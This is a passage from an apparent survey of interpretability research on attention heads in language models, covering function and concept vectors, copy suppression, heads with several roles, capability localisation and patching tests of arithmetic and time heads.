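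Steering and reading both succeeded, with accuracy above 10 per cent, in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. In 10, steering worked but the lens did not find the answer at any layer. The reverse happened in only 3. For capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1, adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88 per cent accuracy, but the right token was in the lens's top ten on at most 5.6 per cent of prompts. A small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, and none of Nadaf's methods could read it in the other 5.

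Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A steered model passed if the answer appeared anywhere in a few generated tokens, whereas the lens was scored only on the next token. A model that wrote "the city of Paris" would pass the first test and fail the second. This could explain why, for Llama's capitals, the lens gave the answer on at most 7.8 per cent of prompts even with the vector added. That result is otherwise puzzling, because at the last layer the lens gives the model's own prediction for the next token, which should agree with an accurate output.

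For the best-performing tasks in Llama, accuracy also fell by less than 10 points when Nadaf's vectors came from one phrasing and were tested on another. Once the task was known, how closely two vectors pointed in the same direction barely helped predict whether one would work in place of the other.

### Causing a task and representing it

Changing the answer format is a harder test than rewording. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) presented seven relations, such as antonym and cause to effect, as open-ended questions in English and in another language, and as multiple choice. They used two Llama and two Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and picked heads in two ways. The first was the patching procedure of Todd and colleagues, applied across all the formats. The second compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and checked whether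 they were more alike when the prompts shared a relation, whatever the format, without considering the head's effect on the model's output. They called the summed output of the heads that did best on this second test a concept vector.

The top five heads found by the two procedures did not overlap in any of the four models, and the top twenty shared 1, 0, 4 and 1 heads. Function vectors for the same relation pointed in nearly unrelated directions when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts.

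Nadaf's result is a warning against reading much into direction alone, but the vectors also behaved differently. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended in "salty", then added an antonym vector:

| Where the vector came from | Function vector mainly raises | Concept vector mainly raises |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
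| Open-ended, French | The beginnings of French words (+31 and +27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts encodes "answer with a bracketed letter" as well as the relation, so "antonym in this format" would be a more accurate label for its heads than "antonym". Concept vectors kept the relation and dropped most of the format, but they usually had smaller effects than function vectors. They could strengthen a relation already in the prompt but did almost nothing on prompts without examples.

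Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads might detect the relation for the function-vector heads to act on, or might be a backup for them. Their patching results make a simple backup unlikely. Restoring one of two substitutes is enough to bring a behaviour back, as in the OR column of the toy network, but restoring the concept heads one at a time did not bring the behaviour back.

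## What attention heads do on ordinary text

Most of the roles described so far come from prompts that researchers wrote to bring out one behaviour. A head that copies names in sentences about John and Mary also runs on all the other text the model processes, such as recipes, court rulings and code, and the name sentences don't show what it does there. To find out, researchers run the model on a large, varied sample of text, preferably the kind it was trained on, and look at where the head attends and what it outputs. They may find that the head has the same role on this text, that the role is one case of a more general one, or that it is one of several unrelated jobs the head does.

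### Two heads studied in 2023

In 2023, researchers who had traced how a small four-layer transformer fills in Python documentation noticed that one of its heads, 1.4, worked as an induction head at one position in a prompt and attended to the last few tokens at another. They ran the model on 5,000 samples of its training data, a mixture of web text and code, and collected about 5 million attention patterns, each showing where the head attended from one position. They assigned a pattern to a known behaviour only if that behaviour made up at least 95 per cent of it. The most common behaviour was attending to the last few tokens, followed by inactivity, in which the head attended to the markers that open and close a text. Many patterns fitted no category, including about 87 per cent of those at two of the tokens that begin an indented line of code. The researchers believed that in most of that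 87 per cent, the head attended to an earlier line with deeper indentation.

They then wrote a set of prompts for each of three behaviours. At the position where the behaviour appeared, they forced the head to attend only to the marker at the start of the text.

| Behaviour | Right token ranked first: intact | Ablated | Probability of right token: intact | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction (120 prompts) | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
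| Attending to deeper indentation (50) | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Attending to previous tokens (50) | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

The same intervention at other positions made little difference, so the head matters for all three behaviours. The researchers designed the templates to need the head, so the effect sizes do not show how much it matters in ordinary code. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, points out that ablating such a head disrupts several functions at once, so the damage shows that the head is important but not what it does.

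Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the name circuit, gave nearly the opposite result. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, argued that a single description covers most of what it does on any text. Take the prompt "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict "love", because it has already appeared.
2. Head 10.7 responds to that prediction at the current position by attending to the earlier "love".
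3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The negative name mover performs copy suppression on names. On the John and Mary sentences, the name movers cause the model to predict the recipient, so the negative name mover attends to the recipient's name and lowers its logit.

McDougall and colleagues tested this on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5 per cent of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of the head's reduction of the model's loss. In 80 per cent of the sample, a token from the context was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, the head gave that token one of its two highest attention weights, and the token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. The head's weights show the same pattern. For 84.70 per cent of the tokens in the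 vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten that the head suppresses most. When the researchers gave the head a prediction of a particular token and compared its attention scores for all the tokens, the predicted token scored highest in 95.72 per cent of cases.

The most demanding test removed everything the head does except copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues kept its output only from the 5 per cent of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of those kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. Everything else they replaced with averages or deleted. They scored the result by

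$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

where $D$ is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the altered model's next-token probabilities lie from the intact model's. If removing the head gave a divergence of 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.023, the score would be 77 per cent. The measured score was 76.9 per cent, and it rose to 88.1 per cent on the hundredth of the text where the head mattered most.

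The remaining 23 per cent might be other roles or copy suppression that the filter captured badly. The score covers only the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of its effect on the loss. The filter also leaves the head's attention weights unchanged, so the description covers what the head does when it attends strongly, but not how strongly it will attend in a given context. Even so, no earlier account of a head in a full language model had included a figure for how much of the head's behaviour on general text it explained.

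Copy suppression also explains some puzzling results from narrower studies. Olsson and colleagues had found heads that do the reverse of induction, lowering the logit of the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. On repeated random tokens, head 10.7 does this more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small. It also has the highest copy-suppression score on the name task. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, the two negative name movers accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation, because they had less of a prediction to suppress.

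### How common heads with several roles are

Two heads do not show which kind is typical. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the text where it is active. Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder per layer on the outputs of all its heads joined end to end, so each feature direction $d_i$ divides into one slice per head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

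$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

If the slice for head 2 has length 0.9 and the lengths of the other eleven slices add up to 0.6, head 2 has a share of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6.

For each head in GPT-2 small, Kissane and colleagues read through the ten autoencoder features with the largest shares. In 14 heads, all ten were closely related. The other 130 had unrelated features among their ten, so they estimated that about 90 per cent of the heads have more than one role. They checked one of the 130, head 10.2, without the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it copies digits seen earlier, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also predicts the random characters at the end of web addresses. On prompts for each task, ablating 10.2 raised the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer.

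The 90 per cent figure is rough and could be too high or too low. A head whose ten strongest features agree may have other jobs further down the list, and a reader may miss what connects ten features that look unrelated. Allowing one or two exceptions among the ten adds eight heads to the 14. Head 5.10 is a borderline case. All of its features raise the logits of words that suit the surrounding topic, but the topics are unrelated. The annotator classed it as polysemantic, although "context head" would also have been a fair label.

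The inspection also provides an independent check on the roles Wang and colleagues gave to heads in the name circuit. Some heads largely matched their descriptions. Head 4.11 looked like a previous token head, 6.9 like an induction head, and the name mover 9.9 like a head that copies, usually names. Others had features with no obvious connection to their roles in the circuit. Eight of the ten features for the inhibition head 7.9 concerned reasoning and justification, in phrases such as "of which" and "just because", and the features of the backup name mover 10.6 concerned official titles. This is probably because the name task is a small part of what these heads do.

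How specialised attention heads appear depends on the categories used to describe them. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) ran a larger model, Mistral-7B, on passages from four novels and sorted the attention of its 1,024 heads into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, to tokens 17 to 64 back, or to an earlier occurrence of the current token. Oskin excluded the roughly 60 per cent of attention that went to tokens heads default to when they have nothing to contribute. The median head gave only 23 per cent of its remaining attention to its most frequent operation. Only one head was nearly pure, meaning that it performed almost entirely one operation, while 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure, all of them attending to nearby text.

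Most of these operations are defined by how many tokens back a head attends. That suits Oskin's purpose of extending a model's context, but it is a poor guide to function. A head that always attended to the subject of the sentence would look diffuse, because the subject can be any number of tokens back. The census also covers only where heads read, and the digit-copying and web-address roles in 10.2 show that what a head writes can matter as much.

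### Looking inside the heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) closely studied a few heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their viewer, also called HeadVis, shows the passages where a head attends most strongly and lets the user go from there to the head's internal activity. Anthropic released the code, and according to Neuronpedia's *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, the viewer now covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

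Luger and colleagues used four kinds of evidence to judge whether a head has one role or several. The simplest is a list of which tokens attend to which. The next is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so that the vectors can be plotted in two dimensions. The researchers applied PCA to the head's queries, keys and outputs at the token pairs where its output was largest.

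The other two depend on features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, had shown how to split an attention score into feature pairs. Before the softmax, the score between a query position $q$ and a key position $k$ is $x_q W_{QK} x_k^\top$. Writing each residual-stream vector as a sum of feature directions $f_i$, with strengths $a_i$ at $q$ and $b_j$ at $k$, gives

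$$\text{score}(q,k) \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \left(f_i W_{QK} f_j^\top\right)$$

plus terms for whatever the features fail to capture. A pair with strengths 3 and 2 and an interaction of 0.5 contributes 3 to the score. Listing the largest terms is called QK attribution, and it shows why the head attended where it did. OV attribution does the same for what the head writes.

These lists apply to one example at a time. To compare features in general, Luger and colleagues passed a feature through the head's query or key weights and looked up which other features ended up pointing the same way. The result, which they call virtual weights, depends on the model's weights and not on any particular text.

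| Evidence | Sign of several roles | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Token patterns | The token pairs fall into unrelated groups | The head may respond to information that an earlier head wrote at a position, whatever the token there |
| PCA | Separate clusters | The directions with the most variation need not affect the attention score, and a separation may lie outside them |
| QK and OV attribution | Unrelated feature pairs in different examples | Each list explains one pair of positions, so it gives no rule for new inputs |
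| Virtual weights | The nearest features all concern one narrow topic | The comparison covers only the features that the researcher looks up |

All four leave out competition between positions. A head can follow the rule "attend to A if there is one, otherwise to B" by scoring A above B, and that rule is not visible in any single pair of positions.

#### Induction on rhymes

One head whose strongest examples included ordinary induction also attended, in a poem, from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" had not occurred earlier. The largest term in the QK attribution paired a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. As in literal induction, the OV attribution showed the head reading a line break and predicting one. Other heads matched words across languages, opposites, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

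The usual induction score is based on repeated tokens, so it misses this behaviour. On the wider text, the copying was unchanged but a looser match was enough to trigger it, so there was no second role in this case.

#### The line-width head

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model relies partly on a set of early heads that attend from each line break to the previous one and measure the width of the line between them.

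In HeadVis, one of these heads had two further behaviours. The tokenizer splits each year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, and the head attends from the second to the first, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776. It also links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability" in "interpretability". The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the PCA of the queries, keys and outputs, and covered most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked through.

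The year behaviour also shows how a correct description can be too broad. Attention patterns and QK attributions both suggested that the head links a "1" to any three digits that complete a year. Luger and colleagues then changed only the year in a fixed prompt and found that the head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones. The earlier evidence gave no sign of this cutoff, which they found only by testing a range of inputs.

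Gurnee and colleagues used the character-counting heads' behaviour on text outside the original task to predict an error on that task. Some of these heads also attended from a line break to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that record changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose where the model had given a line break a probability of 0.79, the heads attended to both it and the previous line break, and the model's prediction of a line break got worse. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that did serious damage were mostly code symbols or delimiters.

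#### The answer-selection head

Kamath and colleagues found a head that picks the answer to multiple-choice questions. When Haiku is asked which year the Second World War ended, the head attends from the end of the prompt to the option 1945 and copies its label, B. Weakening the "correct answer" features on that option and strengthening them on another changed the model's choice. Kamath and colleagues name heads for their role in the prompt being studied and do not expect it to be a head's only role. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, a study of Llama 3 models, disputes that such features generally explain how models answer these questions, but allows that models may use them in some cases.

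None of the passages on which this head was most active contained a multiple-choice question. Token patterns gave only a vague idea of what it was doing. The PCA plots showed one continuous cloud, which is weak evidence for a single role because such plots can miss separate clusters.

The attributions were more useful. In a multiple-choice question, a sentiment-labelling task and a dialogue between two speakers, the head copied content from a position that the model had marked as relevant to a position about to need it. The features differed completely from case to case, so the head could have had one behaviour or several with the same form. The virtual weights were evidence for one behaviour. After the key weights were applied, the features nearest to "correct answer" were other markers of relevant content. These features point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the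 head's weights bring them together. For the line-width head, the features nearest to a year feature were all about years.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single role, but they are not convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and "copies the relevant content" is too vague to check against the rest. The description of copy suppression was precise enough to turn into a filter and score, but nobody has described the answer-selection head precisely enough for the same test.

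#### The odd one out

The last head attends mainly between places, people and teams, but not according to which ones belong together. It attended to Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for playing on. In a sentence that Luger and colleagues wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for a Madrid team, instead of to Modrić, who did.

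They then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all are in one country, when one is not. In 98 per cent of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own, compared with about 20 per cent expected by chance. The head's weights produce this directly. In the residual stream, a country and its cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key weights are applied, the similarity is −0.47 for a country's own cities and about zero for cities elsewhere. The head therefore gives little attention to members of the same set, which leaves more for other tokens.

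That is strong evidence for the mechanism but much weaker evidence that this mechanism is the head's role. Luger and colleagues checked the ordinary passages again and found that many did not fit the pattern. Some mentioned no places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. They concluded that they had isolated part of what the head does with places.

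One passage made no sense at first but eventually fit. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied Zambia-related information to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the weight to 0.08. When it was replaced with each of the 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27, so the effect is real but the original example was unusually strong. No list of token pairs would have explained the attention, because it depended on the information copied to "a" rather than on the word itself.

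### One broad role or several

The number of roles a head has depends partly on how finely one describes them. Merging Oskin's categories raised the number of nearly pure heads from 1 to 191 without changing the model. In a small two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features that each predict one particular word by induction, which would not normally count as hundreds of roles. Luger and colleagues warn that methods which break attention into single output directions will always split copying in this way. A description can also be too broad, such as "moves useful information to where it is needed", which fits every head in every transformer.

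A more specific label for a head can be useful when it changes what we predict the head will do. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 of GPT-2 small both count as induction heads, but Kissane and colleagues found that 5.1 needs a longer match. They took natural text in which a sequence of at least two tokens repeated, then changed one token so that only a single token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43.

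A broad label must likewise exclude some behaviour. Copy suppression would be the wrong label for a head that attended to tokens the model was not predicting, or that raised the logits of tokens it was. Kamath and colleagues describe heads in Haiku that may also have a single broad role. The same "concordance" heads attended more strongly when a prompt correctly gave the colour of a banana as yellow and when it correctly gave 18 + 5 as 23, and "discordance" heads did the opposite. A general check on whether two things match would explain both results, and the heads' weights are consistent with it, but the evidence comes from very few prompts. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports heads in translation models that help with several different relations between words, and suggests that their outputs share a common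 component. Until someone isolates that component, the results fit several separate roles as well as they fit one general role.

Some disagreements are about how the head treats its inputs, and these can be tested by measurement. The line-width head's activity distinguishes years from split words, although handling both could sensibly be described as one job, rejoining what the tokenizer separated. A cutoff at 1986 would also be odd in a general rejoining mechanism. The head's responses to "@@" and to line breaks are better candidates for merging, because both mark a point from which to start counting. This description also explains why a stray "@@" disrupts the count.

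Other descriptions of a head's role only seem to conflict. One could call head 10.7 a calibration head, because its direct effect makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, whereas most other heads make it more overconfident. McDougall and colleagues suggest reducing overconfidence and holding back naive copying as possible reasons why such heads form. The same head can both suppress copies and reduce overconfidence, because the second is a consequence of the first.

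A head with several roles can write each behaviour in a different direction, so later components can tell them apart, whereas a neuron writes along only one direction and its different meanings come out mixed. Luger and colleagues propose using this for a more direct test, which they have not carried out. They would replace a head such as the line-width one with three heads that have one behaviour each, and check that their combined output matches the original. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, which splits the space where queries and keys meet into a few readable parts, is a step towards the same goal. Such a split assumes that each behaviour is contained entirely within the head. However, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) broke a model's weights into simpler pieces without regard to head boundaries, and most of the interpretable attention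 pieces it found spanned several heads.

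## Arithmetic, date and time heads moved between prompts

Researchers can look for a head's roles by reading through its activity on a large sample of text. They can also start from an ability, such as solving maths problems, and look for the heads it depends on. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ability often depends on very few heads. The study covered six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and between 512 and 1,920 heads. Removing five heads could cut accuracy on a benchmark by 60 percentage points while barely changing general language abilities. In one case, a single head accounted for most of the drop.

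### Finding a few heads with few measurements

The obvious way to find such heads is to ablate them one at a time and rerun the benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so this takes 1,024 evaluations, and 5,120 if the experimenter picks five heads in turn and retests all the others after each pick. Compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing, needs far fewer. It recovers a long list of numbers from a small set of measurements, on the assumption that nearly all the numbers are close to zero. Bair and colleagues applied it to heads as follows:

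1. Draw $M$ random masks, each a list of heads to switch off, so that every head appears in about the same number of masks.
2. For each mask, set the outputs of the listed heads to zero and measure the model's accuracy on the task.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the accuracy from which heads were off.
4. Keep the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

Step 3 uses a regression called the Lasso:

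$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

Here $y$ lists the $M$ accuracies, $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with nothing removed, and $\Phi$ is a table with a 1 wherever a head was off in a run. The coefficient $x_j$ estimates how much accuracy changes when head $j$ is off. The last term penalises nonzero coefficients, so only heads with a clear effect keep one.

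For maths in Llama 3.1 8B, 100 masks were enough. Each switched off 2 per cent of the heads, or about 20, so each head was off in only about two runs. With so little data, the method can identify a head only if its effect is large and the other heads' effects roughly add up. The regression treats interactions between heads as noise. Two heads that can replace each other would rarely be off in the same run, so both would get a coefficient near zero, and the method misses them just as ablating single heads does.

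| Model | Task | Change after ablating five heads (points) | Change on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Maths word problems | −60.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths word problems | −40.6 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Maths word problems | −22.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Writing short programs | −49.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Writing short programs | −11.7 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Producing swear words on request | −80.0 | −0.5 |

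Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on the word problems by 6 points. Removing the heads found with word problems also lowered the score on a separate set of plain sums by 60 points, so those heads are not tied to one dataset. Mean and zero ablation gave similar losses on the word problems, 36.3 and 40.6 points. The swearing result, where one head accounts for a loss of about 82 points, is the most dramatic but the least secure, because the score counts swear words in the answers to 12 prompts, six of which had already been used to find the heads.

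The top-five lists of heads are less stable than the losses. Bair and colleagues used the ranking from ablating heads one at a time as ground truth. The search with 100 masks recovered a third of that ranking's top five on average, and 300 masks recovered just over half. Most of the loss on maths comes from two heads, L15.H13 (head 13 of layer 15) and L16.H21, which together account for 35 points. The other three places on the list are largely noise. Earlier work on arithmetic in the same model had found that L16.H21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and L15.H13 to the second.

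Some of the selectivity comes from how Bair and colleagues chose the heads. Their search also returned what they call universal heads, which damage almost every ability when ablated. Ablating L1.H29 in Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by 81 points on maths and 38 on the general benchmarks, and the model sometimes repeated one sentence of its reasoning over and over. Bair and colleagues removed these heads from the lists before measuring the effect on other abilities. This is reasonable when looking for specialised heads, but the losses of about 1 point on general benchmarks apply only to the remaining heads. The general benchmarks are also all multiple choice, whereas both coding tests require the model to write a program. A head needed for writing long, structured answers could therefore be mistaken for a coding head.

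Bair and colleagues report that their heads are necessary but not sufficient for the task. When they kept the task's own heads and removed most of the others, the model did poorly. The five heads therefore explain the drop in performance when they are removed, but not the ability as a whole.

### Four tests of a role

A stress test, also from 2026, examined what more one can say about heads like these. It covered Qwen, Llama and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and five families of one-step question:

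- sums (add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers)
- comparison (which of four numbers is largest, smallest, closest and so on)
- digits (whether a number is odd or even, prime or composite)
- dates (which of two dates comes before or after)
- times (what time it is some hours before or after a given time)

Questions about capital cities served as a control. Each family had 25 questions in a fixed format. The stress test had a separate step for each of four kinds of evidence.

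**Necessity.** Ablating the head damages the behaviour. The screen set each head to zero and recorded how far the log-probability of the right answer fell, in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. A fall of 1 nat divides the probability by about 2.7. It ranked heads by selectivity, the damage to the target family minus the damage to the worst-hit other family:

$$s_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{f \neq \text{target}} \Delta_f(h)$$

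A simple classifier can identify the requested operation from the head's activation. It averages the activations for each operation and assigns a new activation to the operation with the nearest average.

**Repair in the same prompt.** After ablating the head everywhere, the experimenter puts its original activation back at some token positions and measures

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{damage from full ablation} - \text{damage left after restoring}}{\text{damage from full ablation}}$$

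If restoring the question positions repairs the damage, the head matters while the model reads the question (prompt-side). If restoring the answer positions repairs it, the head matters while the model writes the answer (answer-side).

The experimenter copies the head's activation from a source prompt into a target prompt that requires a different computation. If the head carries the computation, the target's answer should move towards the source's answer by more than it does under matched controls.

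Most selected heads did well on the earlier steps. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and question family, including capitals, ablating the top five heads did clearly selective damage. The operation could often be decoded from a head's activation as well. In Llama, the classifier distinguished the types of digit question with 92 per cent accuracy from the activation of one head. But randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the question families at least as well as the selected ones. Every head reads from a residual stream full of information about the prompt, so some of it will show up in almost any head's output.

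### Times in Qwen

The heads selected for time questions in Qwen looked the most likely to carry out a specific operation. Ablating all five lowered the log-probability of the right time by 1.875 nats, cutting its probability by a factor of about 6.5. The loss in any other question family was at most 0.486 nats. The strongest of the five was L0.H0, in the model's first layer. Restoring it over the second half of the question repaired 82 per cent of the damage from ablating it, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired 6 per cent. The head is thus selectively necessary for time questions and acts while the model processes the question.

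If the source prompt asks for the time 3 hours after 5:00 and the target prompt asks for the time 3 hours before 5:00, the right answer to the target is 2:00. If L0.H0 carries "add", copying its activation from source to target should raise the probability of 8:00. On real pairs of this kind, the patch raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209, more than tripling its probability. Without a further control, an experimenter could report that the head carries the choice between adding and subtracting hours.

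The control repeated the patch with a source prompt that requires the same computation as the target in a different context. This patch brings no new operation into the target, so a head that carries only the operation should not change the answer. The log-probability of the source's answer still rose by 1.338, slightly more than before. Because the rise occurs even when the operation stays the same, it cannot be evidence that the operation moved. Subtracting the control leaves −0.129 for the operation itself.

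Other details fit this reading. The patch also raised impossible times and answers in the wrong format, and the control patch lowered the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 62.5 to 50 per cent. A head in the first layer receives only the token vectors, so its output depends on the prompt's words and their positions. Copying that output over a whole prompt probably gives later layers much information about the other prompt's wording, which pulls the answer towards that prompt in general.

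L0.H0 is also one of the five maths heads that Bair and colleagues found in Qwen 2.5 7B, apparently the same model. "Maths head" and "time head" both fairly describe what removing it damages, but neither label describes the information it passes on.

### The other combinations

The rows below show the heads that came closest to a clean result. Each repair column gives the share of the ablation damage undone by restoring one set of positions. For the question, the figure is for the second half alone if restoring only that half worked better.

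| Model and family | Head | Repair from question positions | Repair from answer positions | Change in source answer after transfer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | L0.H0 | 0.82 | 0.06 | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | L0.H5 | 1.00 | −0.02 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | L8.H11 | 0.95 | 0.21 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | L6.H4 | 1.04 | −0.02 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | L25.H12 | 1.02 | −0.02 | +0.001 |
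| Mistral, comparison | L8.H1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | +0.126 (controls moved as much) |
| Qwen, sums | L23.H12 | 0.02 | 1.00 | not a prompt-side head |

None of the prompt-side heads passed the patching test. Some patches did nothing, one moved the answer away from the source prompt's answer, and the two that moved it in the right direction had controls that moved it just as far. In Mistral, copying all five comparison heads changed the top answer on about 10 per cent of the prompts and lowered accuracy from 73 to 64.5 per cent. A control whose source prompt had the same answer as the target but asked for a different comparison lowered accuracy more, from 72.5 to 60 per cent.

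Scoring Llama's top five digit heads together gives a result that describes none of them individually. As a set they were highly selective, and restoring them over the second half of the question repaired 42 per cent of the damage. Individually, two mattered only while the model was writing its answer, L0.H5 mattered only while the model was reading the question, and another mattered somewhat at both stages.

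The sums head in Qwen, L23.H12, is needed at the answer. Ablating the five sums heads, of which it is the strongest, made plausible wrong answers more probable. But a larger test, on 120 sums with written-out answers, suggested that L23.H12 is not specific to arithmetic. Ablating it turned 9.2 per cent of the answers from right to wrong and did 10 per cent damage on another family, mostly on times. The head had looked selective in the original screen, which scored the log-probability of one answer on 25 questions.

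### What the failures can establish

The full transfer test with matched controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, though these included all three models and all five families of computation. The main results are limited to attention heads.

A failed transfer means little unless the method can detect a successful one, so the stress test included two positive controls. The first used a function vector, which starts a task when added to the residual stream. On Qwen prompts that did not specify which comparison to make, adding the vector raised success from 26.7 to 80 per cent. When the prompt named the opposite comparison, success stayed at zero. Supplying a missing instruction is evidently much easier than overriding an existing one, which all the head transfers described above had to do. Opiełka and colleagues found the opposite limit in their concept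 vectors, which could strengthen a relation already in the prompt but could hardly supply a missing one.

The second control did test overriding, in a two-layer model trained from scratch to add and subtract modulo 10. All three training runs learned the task perfectly, but the residual stream at the instruction's position held a compact signal for the operation in only one. In that run, adding the difference between the average "add" and "subtract" states raised the rate of switched answers from 4 to 94 per cent, against 33 per cent for the best random change of equal size. The method can therefore find a portable operation if the model has stored one compactly. However, this test used a residual-stream state in a toy model, and the same procedure may not detect an operation carried by a head in a 7-billion-parameter model.

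A further test used two-step expressions, in case a portable operation appears only when a model has to combine operations. In Qwen, the direction that separates plus from minus in expressions of the form (a ± b) × c was easy to read. If that direction controlled the operation, pushing the state along it would change the answer to (7 − 2) × 3 from 15 to 27. The answer switched in 0 of 32 trials from minus to plus, and in 0 of 32 from plus to minus. With so few trials, the true rate could still be as high as 10.9 per cent, but it is very unlikely to reach 30 per cent, the effect size set in advance. Expressions of the form (a ± b) + c gave the same result.

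For the multiplication form, pushing in one of the two directions hardly affected the model, which weakens that half of the result. No positive control showed that any change at that layer could switch the operation. An attempt to repeat the experiment in Llama failed for technical reasons before the intervention.

### From a classification to local descriptions

The first version of this work proposed a general classification of head roles. The revision still describes particular heads in particular models as prompt-side or answer-side, but it states that the evidence does not establish general classes. This change is right, because the repair test shows only when a head is needed. Calling a group of such heads "stabilisers", for instance, adds a claim about what they do for the model, and the only evidence for that claim is that the alternative failed. A few heads in three models, each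 tested on one template per question type, are also a narrow base for a general classification.

The screen is good at finding specialised heads but misses most shared ones, which biases any such classification. Its ranking subtracts the damage to the worst-hit other family, so a head that serves two families equally well ranks low for both. No two families had the same top five heads in any of the three models, but because of this bias, that is weak evidence that each kind of computation has its own heads.

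In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same mechanism to add months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. Asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The researchers identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that write the sum. Zeroing these cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86 per cent. This might also explain why L16.H21, one of the two main maths heads in Llama according to Bair and colleagues, came first in the stress test's list for times but is absent from its list for sums.

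### Is transfer a fair demand?

Feucht and colleagues also provide the strongest evidence that a component can meet the demand. They trained a small set of directions in the last token's residual stream to carry the result of each task, then replaced only the part of the state along those directions with its value on another prompt. Copying this part from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", about as reliably as it answers month questions normally. Copying it from a month question into a sum made the model give the expected number in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never made it name a month. The patch therefore transferred a specific quantity without the month format, which the time patch in Qwen failed to do. When the model had answered a month question wrongly, the patch still recovered the right sum in 63 per cent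 of cases, so the error came later, in the conversion from number to month.

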